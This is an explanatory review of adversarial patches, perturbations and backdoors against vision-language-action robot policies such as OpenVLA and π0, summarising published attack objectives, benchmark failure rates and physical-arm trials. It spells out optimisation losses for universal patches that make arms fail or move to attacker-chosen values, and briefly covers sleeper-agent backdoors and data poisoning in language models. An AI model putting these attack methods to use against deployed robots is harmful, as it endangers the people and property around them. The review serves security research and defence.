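# Adversarial patches, perturbations and backdoors against vision-language-action robot policies

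## How vision-language-action policies work and how they can be attacked

A vision-language-action policy, or VLA policy, is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Given a picture of a tabletop and the sentence "pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket", it returns the next movement of the arm. Older robots divide this work among separate programs for perception, planning and control, which engineers can inspect one at a time. A VLA policy does all of it in one network, and much of that network's knowledge comes from an existing vision-language model, which learned to connect pictures and text from web data.

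An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, sometimes too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make an image-processing network err. An adversarial patch confines the change to one visible region, which the attacker can print and place in front of the camera. To plant a backdoor, the attacker tampers with training so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, which can be a particular object, pattern, phrase or robot pose.

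Most of what researchers know about these attacks comes from studying image classifiers, which assign one label to each picture, and language models. A robot arm differs from these targets in two ways. Its outputs are quantities, so an error can be too small to matter. It also works in a closed loop, where each action changes the scene and the policy then acts on the new picture. This feedback could help an attacked robot recover, or it could carry the arm further off course. Only experiments can show how far the earlier findings apply to robots.

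### One control cycle

OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters and public weights, is the easiest to follow from picture to movement. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a design in which a camera supplies one image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, each divide the image into small squares and compute a list of numbers for every square, and the model joins the two lists. SigLIP provides information about what things are, and DINOv2 adds finer detail about where they are. A small network called the projector converts the joined lists into the same form as the language model's word inputs. The language model, Llama 2, then processes the picture and instruction together and produces seven numbers for the arm: three for changes in position, three for rotation, and one for opening or closing the gripper. The arm makes this small movement, the camera takes another picture,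 and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a consumer graphics card.

OpenVLA does not use earlier frames when it chooses an action. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) gives its history length as a single image. If an attacker corrupts one frame, one small movement goes wrong, and the policy then acts on the next clean image from wherever the arm has ended up. A patch that stays in view corrupts every frame and so disrupts every movement.

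In the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) treat the vision encoder as the main entry point for altered images and say that developers usually freeze it during robot training or adjust it only lightly. OpenVLA is an exception, since its developers found that they had to fine-tune the encoder to get good control. If an encoder stays close to its public version after robot training, an attacker can design altered images using the public version and hope that they also fool the robot.

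### Three ways to produce a movement

A language model picks from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA represents robot movements as tokens. For each of the seven numbers in an action, it divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. These bins replace the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. Producing an action then becomes a sequence of seven classification problems with 256 classes each.

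This resembles seven image classifiers, except that the classes are ordered along a numerical scale. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) puts the distance between neighbouring bins at about 0.007, so an attack that only shifts the output to the next bin barely moves the arm. Changing the label is enough to defeat an image classifier, but an attack on OpenVLA has to shift the output by many bins or push it in a direction that adds up over successive steps.

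Generating tokens one after another is also slow. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured 0.33 seconds for one OpenVLA action on a data-centre graphics card. Their variant, OpenVLA-OFT, produces all the outputs in a single pass and replaces the bins with real numbers computed by a small added network. Training minimises the average absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated movements. Because a single pass is so fast, the model can predict an action chunk, which is a sequence of movements predicted from one observation and executed before the next prediction. In simulated tests, the model executed chunks of eight movements before taking in a new image, and produced actions 26 times faster than the original. The security drawback is that one corrupted image now affects eight movements.

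If half the human demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that predicts a single best movement may choose a path between the two and hit the cup. Flow matching avoids this by learning a distribution of movements and sampling from it. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) at the company Physical Intelligence used flow matching in a policy with 3.3 billion parameters.

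During training they take a demonstrated action chunk A and random noise ε of the same shape, and mix them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

A(τ) = τ·A + (1 − τ)·ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated chunk. The network receives the mixture together with the observation o (images, instruction and joint angles) and learns to predict the velocity A − ε, which is the direction from the noise to the action. Black and colleagues print this target with the opposite sign, but their own rule for generating actions needs A − ε, the form that Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, use for the same models. To produce a movement, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes small steps along the learned velocity field v. This is the Euler update:

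A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ·v(A(τ), o)

With δ = 0.1, the policy takes ten steps from noise to action. For example, if the action is a single number, the noise is 1.0 and the right action is 0.2, then the ideal velocity is −0.8. Each step adds −0.08, so ten steps lead from 1.0 to 0.2. A trained network only approximates this velocity and recomputes it at every step, so the real path can bend.

The observation stays the same throughout the ten steps, so π0 processes the images and the instruction once and reuses the stored result. A corrupted image therefore affects every step from noise to action. Tae and Lee found that a patch aimed at the first step alone can be enough to disrupt the whole process.

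π0 predicts 50 actions at a time but does not run them all. Robots that receive 20 commands a second carry out 16 and then take a new picture, every 0.8 seconds; robots that receive 50 commands a second carry out 25, which takes half a second. In between they move without visual correction. The developers had also tried averaging the predictions of overlapping chunks, which might have diluted one bad prediction, and dropped the idea because the robots performed worse.

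The successor, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), also uses flow matching to produce movements, but it first writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate". The movement then depends on the images and this subtask, not directly on the original instruction. A misleading image can therefore distort the movement itself or lead the model to write the wrong subtask, which the arm then carries out competently.

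### Learning from demonstrations

These policies learn by imitation. People steer a robot through tasks by remote control, and a dataset records what the cameras showed, what the instruction was and how the person moved the arm. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log π(a | o, ℓ)

where π(a | o, ℓ) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action a after observation o and instruction ℓ, and the sum runs over all recorded moments. The loss falls as the policy assigns more probability to what the person did. OpenVLA-OFT's absolute difference and π0's velocity error are other ways of scoring the same imitation.

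The training objective has no term for situations that no demonstrator entered. The π0 team noticed a version of this problem that arises without an attacker. People who perform a task well rarely make mistakes, so a policy trained only on their best work learns little about recovering from them. The team therefore trained first on more than 10,000 hours of varied and partly clumsy data, then on a smaller set of polished demonstrations. An attack that pushes an arm into an unfamiliar position exploits the same gap in training.

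Few laboratories can collect data on that scale. OpenVLA's developers used 970,000 recorded episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a dataset pooled from many institutions. Other groups usually download finished weights and fine-tune them on a few hundred demonstrations of their own. Li and colleagues count this supply chain as an attack surface because the people who train a policy often cannot vouch for every source. Public weights also make it easier for an attacker to compute perturbations in advance.

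### What LIBERO measures

Most of the quantitative results in this field come from LIBERO, a simulated tabletop with a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built it, in *LIBERO*, to study robots that learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Attack researchers mainly use four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the robot must put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and only their locations tell them apart. The Object suite changes the object to pick up, the Goal suite keeps the objects the same but changes the goal, and the Long suite uses longer sequences of steps. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations, so a policy trained on one suite has 500 to learn from.

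The simulator counts an episode as a success once all of the task's logical conditions, such as In(soup, basket), hold. The clean success rate is the share of episodes that a policy completes without an attack. Kim and colleagues raised OpenVLA's rate from 76.5% to 97.1% across the four suites and reported 94.2% for π0.

Even scores this high do not show that a policy can cope with changes to its task or surroundings. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that policies with more than 90% success nearly collapse when the experimenters move the objects. On the Goal suite, π0.5 still completed 38% of episodes, but OpenVLA and π0 completed none. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), policies still carried out the grasp after the researchers removed the target object, and they moved almost identically when the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless tokens. The researchers caution that these observations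 do not prove memorisation. Across 17 policies, ordinary disturbances during an episode, such as a relocated object or a blocked view, lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average.

In attack research, a drop in success is therefore weak evidence by itself. A policy that fails when a bowl moves may also fail because a brightly coloured square covers part of the view, whatever is printed on it. Experiments need a control, such as a patch of random noise of the same size and position, and Wang and colleagues included one. Sample size also matters. *LIBERO-PRO* follows the original protocol of 50 test episodes per task, or 500 per suite. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error for a suite is about 2 points, so small differences between two attacks mean little.

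### What the attacker changes, and when

Li and colleagues sort attacks by timing: an attacker either corrupts training or interferes while the robot runs. Access and target complete the picture.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker needs | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-image perturbation | While the robot runs | A way into the image stream between camera and policy, and a model on which to compute the change | Potentially every pixel, each by a small amount |
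| Adversarial patch | Computes it beforehand, then places it in the scene | Physical access to the scene or the robot, and a model on which to compute the patch | One bounded, visible region of the image |
| Backdoor | During training, with the trigger following later | Influence over the demonstrations, the training run or the weights that others download | The weights of the policy |

A full-image perturbation is in theory the most flexible of the three, but it is also the hardest to deliver. An attacker can't print a change to every pixel of a moving scene, so they generally need to have already broken into the robot's software, and with that much access they may have simpler ways to cause damage. Researchers mainly use it as a stress test to see how sensitive the network is when the attacker has every advantage.

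A patch is easier to notice than a subtle perturbation, but it can be used more widely. Tae and Lee describe a typical case. Their attacker uses the policy's weights to compute a patch offline, then places it on the robot's gripper, where it covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image and measures two to three centimetres. The patch is universal, meaning that it is optimised once and works unchanged across tasks, scenes and episodes. The attacker does not alter the weights, the instruction or the joint readings, and does not need to interact with the model after placing the patch.

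The offline stage in that scenario is white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. Gradients show how a slight change to each pixel would alter the output, so a computer can improve a patch step by step instead of guessing. A black-box attacker lacks this information. One common workaround is to compute the attack on a different model and rely on transfer, which is when an attack built on one model also affects another. OpenVLA's weights are open to anyone, so attackers can easily get white-box access to the base model, but not necessarily to a version that a company has fine-tuned for its own robots.

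Backdoors require the least access to the robot's surroundings and the most influence over the policy before it is deployed. An attacker who can only insert altered examples into a dataset is limited by the poisoning rate, the share of training demonstrations that are altered. Altering five demonstrations in a LIBERO suite of 500 gives a rate of 1%. An attacker who publishes trained weights has no such limit. In both cases, the policy must keep a high success rate on clean inputs, or users will discard it before the trigger appears.

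Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack only has to make the task fail, for example by making the robot drop a cup. A targeted attack has to produce a particular movement or outcome, such as reliably carrying the cup to a place the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder and often more worrying, because they give the attacker control of the robot rather than just disrupting its task.

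### Two numbers for the same run

Papers report an attack's strength in ways that do not compare directly. Suppose that a policy completes 76 of 100 episodes without a patch. With the patch it completes 38, all of them episodes that it also completed before. The failure rate is the share of attacked episodes that fail, here 62%. A relative attack success rate leaves aside the episodes that the policy would have failed anyway and asks what share of its original successes the patch destroyed:

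(76 − 38) / 76 = 50%

Both figures are correct. A blank sticker with no effect would have a failure rate of 24% and a relative attack success rate of 0%, so a failure rate means little without the clean success rate. For a policy that completes 97% of episodes, the two measures never differ by more than three points, so the choice between them matters mainly for weaker policies. Clean success rates can also differ widely for a policy of the same name. Kim and colleagues report that π0 completed 94.2% of episodes, while *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which tested its own selection of eight tasks, reports 63.8%.

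"Attack success rate" has another meaning for targeted attacks and backdoors: the share of episodes in which the robot does what the attacker wanted. By this measure, an attack that only makes the robot freeze counts as a failure, even though the robot doesn't complete its task.

The success rate also doesn't measure how the arm moved. LIBERO counts an episode as a success if the robot reaches its goal, even if the arm swings close to a person's face on the way. Wang and colleagues therefore add a measure for single actions, the normalised action discrepancy. It divides the error in each of the action's seven numbers by the largest error possible at that moment and averages the results. If a command can range from −1 to 1 and the right value is 0.2, the largest possible error is 1.2. An attacked output of −0.4 is off by 0.6 and scores 0.5. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) examines only episodes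 that succeed under disturbed inputs, to find deterioration that the success rate may hide.

### Six lessons from before robot policies

Printed patches work in the physical world. Tom Brown and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) with a universal sticker that made classifiers report a toaster in many different scenes. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Anish Athalye and colleagues explained that an attack can survive changes of angle and light if it is optimised over many random transformations at once. Wang and colleagues use this method against robots, with random shearing and rotation during optimisation. Tae and Lee's 2026 patch is also universal.

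Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that perturbations computed on one network often fool another that was trained separately. The evidence that attacks transfer between VLA policies is mixed. Tae and Lee cite earlier work in which perturbations carried over between policies with different action outputs, but they suspect that flow matching is one reason why attacks designed for token-based policies do not transfer directly to π0.

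Models and defences that appear robust often fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence or architecture they target. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven of them mainly hid useful gradients from the attacker. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. Similarly, a benchmark had rated the policy π0 as notably robust, but Tae and Lee undermined that finding by targeting the way π0 generates actions.

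Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the kinds of perturbation it was trained on. Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2017) made the method standard. It repeatedly computes the worst perturbation within a fixed limit and trains the model on it. Their classifiers lost some accuracy on clean images, and TRADES, a 2019 method by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, made the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness adjustable. Robot policies show a related limit with disturbances that are not attacks. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, extra training on disturbed scenes from another benchmark did not help a version of OpenVLA-OFT handle new fixed changes. It completed 59.2% of episodes, against 59.3% for a comparable version without that training. The comparison did not test training against patches.

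Because adversarial patches are small, some defenses can guarantee robustness against them. PatchCleanser, published by Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal in 2021, masks different parts of an image in turn and compares the classifier's predictions. For some images, it can prove that no patch up to a given size, anywhere in the image, changes the label. This proof covers only one label for one image, whereas a robot makes a long series of continuous movements, each of which changes the next image. Li and colleagues still listed certified robustness for whole trajectories as an open problem in 2026.

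Backdoors in language models can outlast later training and need few poisoned examples. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues described models that kept writing vulnerable code when a trigger appeared, even after safety training. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, even though the larger ones had trained on far more clean text. That number can't be applied directly to robots, because 250 demonstrations would be half of a LIBERO suite, and an attacker trying to go unnoticed would have to use far fewer.

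## A printed patch that makes OpenVLA fail its tasks

In November 2024 Wang and colleagues released a preprint on adversarial patches against OpenVLA, and they presented the work a year later at ICCV, a computer vision conference. Their patch is a small, colourful square placed within the camera's view, and it is universal, like the toaster sticker that fooled image classifiers in 2017. It was unclear what to optimise the patch for, because a robot arm has no wrong label to target.

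### Three objectives for a robot arm

Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that merely changes OpenVLA's choice of bin may hardly affect the arm. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote three loss functions that account for how the choice of bin changes the arm's movement. For each loss function, an optimiser adjusts the patch δ to minimise the average loss over many recorded images x with their correct actions y.

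The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack, or UADA, pushes each number towards the end of its range that lies farther from the correct value. If the range runs from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2, the upper end is 0.8 away and the lower end 1.2 away, so the target y_adv is −1. The robot executes the most probable bin, but that choice jumps abruptly from one bin to another and gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. UADA works instead with the average of all bin values v, weighted by the probability p that the policy gives to each bin b:

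y_soft = Σ p_b(x + δ) · v_b

L_UADA = E[ Σ (y_soft − y_adv)² ]

The second sum runs over the numbers under attack. If the policy is certain of 0.2, the loss is 1.2² = 1.44. If a half-finished patch moves 10% of the probability to −1, the weighted average drops to 0.08 and the loss to 1.17. The arm would still execute 0.2, but the optimiser already has a direction in which to continue. (Wang and colleagues rescale the bin values to lie between 0 and 1, which changes the size of the loss but not its target.)

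They measure the result with their Normalized Action Discrepancy (NAD). If the finished patch makes the robot execute −0.1 instead of 0.2, the error is 0.3 out of a possible 1.2, and the NAD is 25%. An error of one bin would give an NAD of about 0.6%.

The Untargeted Position-aware Attack, or UPA, looks at the first three numbers together, since they form an arrow that gives the direction and length of the hand's movement:

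L_UPA = E[ α · cos(y_adv, y) + β / ‖y_adv − y‖ ]

Here y_adv is the movement that the policy predicts with the patch in view. The cosine is 1 when the predicted and correct movements point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and the second term shrinks as the distance between them grows. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.8 and β to 0.2. If the correct movement has length 0.3, a sideways movement of the same length gives a loss of 0.47 and a reversed one gives −0.47, so minimising the loss favours patches that send the hand in the opposite direction.

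The Targeted Manipulation Attack, or TMA, makes the policy choose a value t that the attacker has fixed in advance. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the standard training loss of a classifier, with t as the desired answer:

L_TMA = E[ −log p_t(x + δ) ]

In the main experiments t is 0, which should stop the arm from moving along the chosen axis.

As a comparison, the team also adapted an ordinary attack on classifiers, under the name Untargeted Manipulation Attack, or UMA. It lowers the probability of the correct bin and has no preference about where that probability goes:

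L_UMA = E[ log p_y(x + δ) ]

If the argument about neighbouring bins is right, UMA ought to do much less damage than the other three.

### Preparing the patch for different angles

To make the patch less sensitive to the viewing angle, the optimisation rotates the patched picture by a random angle θ before each update and then shears it, which moves a point (u, v) to (u + s₁v, v + s₂u) and turns squares into slanted parallelograms. It makes 50 updates on each batch, with new values of θ, s₁ and s₂ every time. Increasing the number of updates per batch raised the NAD at first, but further increases helped less and made the computation much longer.

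In the simulated tests, however, Wang and colleagues pasted the patch into the image undistorted, so the results don't show whether the random distortions helped. They chose a fixed place for each LIBERO suite where the patch would not hide an object or the robot, which removes a blocked view as an alternative explanation for failures.

### The plain classifier loss works too

Wang and colleagues tested the patches on four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned on one LIBERO suite, and ran the usual 500 episodes per patch on each version. They made one set of patches using the version trained on the Long suite, and a second set using the original OpenVLA and BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robots. They call the second setup "physical", although they still tested it in the simulator.

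| Patch | Numbers attacked | NAD, built on LIBERO-Long | Average failure rate, built on LIBERO-Long | NAD, built on real recordings | Average failure rate, built on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.5% | – | 23.5% |
| Random noise | – | – | 28.3% | – | 28.3% |
| UMA | first | 14.1% | 99.8% | 26.7% | 73.8% |
| UMA | first three | 11.4% | 99.5% | 23.8% | 78.8% |
| UADA | first | 21.0% | 99.8% | 32.6% | 96.8% |
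| UADA | first three | 17.9% | 100% | 27.7% | 100% |
| UPA | first three | 14.5% | 89.7% | 26.9% | 70.7% |
| TMA, value 0 | first three | – | 100% | – | 86.6% |

Random noise raised the average failure rate by only about five percentage points, so the optimised content of the patches caused most of the additional failures. But UMA was almost as destructive as UADA. With patches built on LIBERO-Long that targeted only the first number, the robot completed 4 of 2,000 episodes under UADA and 5 under UMA. Both failure rates were too close to 100% to show which attack was stronger.

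The NAD column helps to explain why the plain loss did so well. On a range from −1 to 1, the largest possible error is always at least 1, so a NAD of 14.1% means an average error of at least 0.14, or about 20 bins. UMA's loss keeps falling as the correct bin becomes less likely, so the optimiser keeps lowering that probability even after the label has changed. An ordinary attack on a classifier doesn't end up in the neighbouring bin, where the error would indeed be harmless.

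UADA did outperform UMA, the plain classifier loss, when the attacker built the patch on real recordings and the victim worked in a simulated scene. UADA patches then caused 96.8% to 100% of episodes to fail, against 73.8% to 78.8% for UMA. On the Object suite, UMA's failure rate fell to about 60% or less while UADA's stayed near 100%. UPA, another loss designed for robots, caused fewer failures than UMA in both arrangements, even though its errors on the same three numbers were larger on average. Smaller errors that always push the same way may do more harm than larger ones that partly cancel, but these experiments can't confirm it.

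TMA's effect depended on which number the patch forced to zero. Patches built on LIBERO-Long made more than 99% of episodes fail when they stopped movement along any one of the three spatial axes. When they forced the fourth number to zero, which controls rotation about one axis, 67.6% failed. Many of the tasks need no such rotation, so in those tasks the attack commanded what the robot would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues also tried targets of ±0.5 and ±1 for the first number and recorded failure rates between 74.2% and 87.8%. The commanded value was on average 0.05 to 0.13 away from the attacker's target, which is better evidence of control than these failure rates.

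### Other groups repeat the attack

Three later groups ran these attacks on OpenVLA in LIBERO. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks under a common protocol. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) compared its own patch with UADA and UPA. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) used the attacks to test a defence.

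| Average failure rate over four suites | No patch | Random noise | UADA | UPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 23.5% | 28.3% | 100% | 89.7% |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | – | – | 100% | 94.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | 25.3% | 46.7% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Wang, Xu and Li | 32.0% | – | 100% | 95.3% |

OpenVLA has almost no resistance to an optimised patch in this simulator, regardless of who runs the test. Wang, Xu and Li also found that the robot almost never succeeded under UMA, even though they built their patches on the Spatial suite. The ranking of the attacks is less certain. UPA's disadvantage disappears in one of the reruns, and Wang and colleagues report a failure rate of 89.7% in their main results but 93.4% in their supplement for the same α and β, so differences of a few percentage points between objectives probably mean little.

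The effect of the noise control also varies between studies. In the rerun by Xu and colleagues, a random patch of about the same size raised the failure rate by 21 percentage points, over four times the increase in the original study. Placement could explain some of the difference, since Wang and colleagues chose locations that left the objects and the arm visible. Still, more than half of the adversarial patch's effect in the rerun came from its pattern.

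Other policies were less affected by the attacks. Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested SpatialVLA, a policy that adds three-dimensional position information and divides its action range into an adaptive grid. It failed 39.5% of episodes under UADA and 43.6% under UPA. They count every failed episode as a successful attack, but the versions of SpatialVLA that they had trained for backdoor experiments failed about 40% of episodes with no trigger present. UADA and UPA may therefore have had hardly any effect on this policy.

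Wang and colleagues had seen a similar limit when they moved their patches to LLaRA, another vision-language policy, in a different simulator. Failure rates rose by between 1 and 15 points, but the comparison didn't include a noise patch, so it's unclear how much of that rise any coloured square would have caused. Later researchers built patches specifically to transfer between models. UADA can't be applied directly to π0, because π0 is a flow-matching policy and has no action bins.

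### On a real arm

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues used a UR10e arm with a gripper and a single fixed webcam. They ran 100 trials, which they describe in the main text as grasping, placing and manipulating objects. Three of the four instructions in their supplement are to put a toy-kitchen item, such as a carrot or corn, on a plate or into a bowl, and the fourth is to turn a pot upright. A UADA patch made the robot fail in just over 43% of trials, without further adaptation to the hardware.

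The 43% figure from the real arm covers only tasks that the policy could complete without the patch, which makes it closer to a relative attack success rate than to the failure rates from the simulator. Some of these failures may still be unrelated to the patch, since a policy that completes a task once can fail the next attempt. The paper describes no trials on the real arm with a random-noise patch, so the share of the 43% that comes from the optimised content is unknown. With 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 53%.

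The drop from 100% to 43% can't be attributed to printing alone, because the robot, camera, tasks and version of the policy also changed between the two tests. In the simulator, the computer pasted exact pixel values into the same spot in every frame, and nothing could cover them. Ink, room lighting and the webcam can all alter how a printed patch looks to the network, and the arm can cover it for part of the episode. The random distortions used during optimisation included changes of angle, but not of colour or brightness. Any of these differences might explain the lower rate, and separating them would take a simulated copy of the real scene with the same tasks and policy.

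If chance failures account for only a small part of the effect, the result shows that it isn't purely an artefact of the simulator, but not that real robots are inherently harder to attack. Wang, Xu and Li later tried a UPA patch, the weakest attack in the original simulations, against OpenVLA on a WidowX arm that had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without the patch and 5 of 20 with it, a 74% relative drop. The test covered one task with few trials and again had no noise patch for comparison, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

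In a third physical test, Li, Zhao and colleagues printed a TMA patch and placed it in front of a Franka arm controlled by π0-fast, a variant of π0 that produces its movements as tokens. The robot failed in 42.5% of trials, nearly the same rate as in the first physical test. In one illustrated trial, the arm lost control and crashed into a rubbish bin. This test is harder to interpret because they give no failure rate for the unpatched policy. The closest comparison is their backdoored version of π0-fast on the same arm, which failed 40% of the time when no trigger was present. If the clean policy failed about as often, the patch had almost no effect, and the similarity to the first test's result is a coincidence.

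### Patch size and image filters

A larger patch gives the optimiser more pixels to change. Wang and colleagues tested TMA patches that covered 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% of the image. As the area grew, the policy's output came closer to the attacker's target and the failure rate rose. They used 5% in the other experiments as a compromise between strength and visibility. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is a square about 50 pixels wide.

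Wang and colleagues also passed the camera images through four standard filters before feeding them to the policy. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction leaves fewer shades of each colour. A median blur replaces every pixel with the median of its surroundings, and added Gaussian noise is meant to drown out the attacker's pattern. They conclude that their patches survive most of these defences. This is unsurprising because such filters are suited to perturbations that spread tiny changes over the whole image. The strongest blur in the test used a window nine pixels wide, which can erase speckles but leaves the larger shapes in a 50-pixel patch. None of the filters is designed to find and remove the patch.

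### Why the patches look like robot joints

Some of the patches resembled the joints of a robot arm, although the loss functions contain no term for the arm's appearance. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because OpenVLA's training images come from a narrow range of camera positions, usually with a single robot in view, so the model may rely heavily on how that robot looks. A patch that imitates a joint could then mislead the policy about where its arm is.

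Xu and colleagues saw the same resemblance in their patches and attributed it to the vision encoder, which they think overfits to robot arms because robot datasets are small and the arm appears in every third-person image. They point out that π0, which was trained on wrist-camera images from the start, withstood their patches better than OpenVLA. The two policies differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

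Wang, Xu and Li provided better evidence by measuring how closely each part of an image matched the encoder's usual features for the robot and for the background. A UADA patch produced strong robot-like features at its own location, as if a second robot had appeared there. They then optimised new UADA patches under a constraint that preserved the real arm's features. Tightening this constraint weakened the attack until it did little more than random noise.

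They also placed a picture of a second, ordinary-looking robot arm in the scene, with no optimised pattern. OpenVLA's success rate fell from an average of 68% to 4%. The experiment can't prove that OpenVLA mistook the second arm for its own, because an extra robot is unfamiliar and these policies also fail when someone moves a bowl. But it does show that an attacker may not need an optimised patch to make the robot fail.

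## Patches that work on models the attacker has never seen

Wang and colleagues could compute gradients through the policy they attacked, which few real attackers can do. In *Manipulation Facing Threats*, released two months before Wang's preprint, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured how much this access matters. They attacked LLaRA on 14 simulated tasks at four levels of access. At the lowest level, a black-box attacker computes the patch on a public vision-language model and relies on it transferring to LLaRA.

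LLaRA failed 14% of episodes without a patch and about 94% with a white-box patch. The black-box patch raised the failure rate only to about 17%. Partial knowledge of the policy helped the attacker very little in this test, as patches made with the two intermediate levels of access raised the rate to about 20%. Blurring the camera image did far more damage than the patches made without full access, causing 61% of episodes to fail.

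Later researchers tried to close this gap with patches they call transferable. The word can mean that a patch works on a new task, on another policy fine-tuned from the same base model, or on a policy with a different architecture and training history. Success in one case doesn't imply success in the others.

### Aiming at features that models share

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces UPA-RFAS, an attack designed specifically to transfer between models. It is a different method from the earlier UPA. The attacker has gradients for one model, the surrogate, but none for the victims. Earlier patches such as UADA's are optimised to change OpenVLA's action bins, so the optimiser can exploit any weakness between the pixels and the bins, including quirks that no other model has.

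UPA-RFAS targets an earlier stage: the features, or lists of numbers, that the vision encoder and projector pass to the language model. Lu and colleagues assume that a fixed matrix A roughly converts the surrogate's features z into the victim's features g:

g(x) = z(x)·A + e(x)

Here e(x) is the part of the victim's features that the conversion misses. If a patch shifts the surrogate's features by Δz, the victim's features must shift by at least a certain amount:

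‖Δg‖ ≥ σ·‖Δz‖ − ε

The number σ is the smallest factor by which A can scale a vector, and ε is the most that a patch can change the missing part. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 1, a shift of 10 in the surrogate guarantees a shift of at least 4 in the victim. If σ is 0.05 instead, the lower bound is −0.5, which doesn't guarantee any shift in the victim.

Lu and colleagues fitted such a conversion between two models, and it explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. The directions the models shared most strongly matched almost perfectly, but σ depends on the worst-matched direction, which these measurements don't describe. The argument therefore makes transfer plausible but doesn't prove it. A shift in features also does no harm unless it changes the robot's movements.

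The optimiser looks for a patch that maximises four terms together. One is the total size of the feature shift. Another is a contrastive term, which compares the clean features zᵢ of each image with the patched features z̃ⱼ of all N images in a batch:

L_con = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, z̃ᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(cos(zᵢ, z̃ⱼ)/T) ]

The constant T sets how sharply L_con depends on differences in similarity. In a batch of two, L_con is close to 0 when each patched image clearly resembles its own clean version. It reaches log 2, about 0.69, when each clean image resembles the other patched image just as much. The size term rewards large shifts of any kind, while the contrastive term favours shifts that make the patched image less like the original.

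The remaining two terms involve the instruction. An attention term makes the instruction's most important words attend more to the patch and less to the rest of the image. A text-matching term pulls the patch's features towards phrases such as "pick up" or "left" and away from the actual instruction.

Before updating the patch, the method also computes a faint perturbation of the training image that weakens the patch's effect, so the patch has to work in spite of it. This imitates computing the patch on a slightly robust model. Attacks computed on slightly robust image classifiers transfer better, but training a robust VLA policy just to serve as a surrogate would take too much compute.

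### Strong transfer to relatives, weak transfer to π0

Lu and colleagues used OpenVLA as the surrogate model. Their patches were 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. They made one set using the OpenVLA version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long, and another using the original OpenVLA with real-robot recordings. They tested both sets in the LIBERO simulator, with 100 episodes per suite. For the older patches (UMA, UADA and TMA), each cell in the table gives the result of the most damaging one.

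| Average success rate of the victim | No patch | Best older patch, built on LIBERO-Long | UPA-RFAS, built on LIBERO-Long | Best older patch, built on real recordings | UPA-RFAS, built on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.3% | 41.3% | 5.8% | 65.0% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 60.8% | 43.5% | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |

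UPA-RFAS transfers well to OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned relative of its surrogate, but on the Long suite the older UMA and UADA patches transfer just as well. They cut the success of OpenVLA-OFT, which was trained separately, from 94% to 3% or 4%. The surrogate and victim had learned that suite from the same demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT has no action bins, so these patches can't depend on bins alone. On the Object suite, the same patches left success at 86% or more, compared with 43% for UPA-RFAS. The older patches therefore seem to overfit more to the scenes and fine-tuning data than to the output format.

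π0 barely reacted to any of the patches. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its different architecture, pretraining, training data and action head. All of these differ at once, so the experiment can't show which one protects π0. The 2.5-point advantage over the best older patch in the LIBERO-Long setup is also within the sampling error of 400 episodes.

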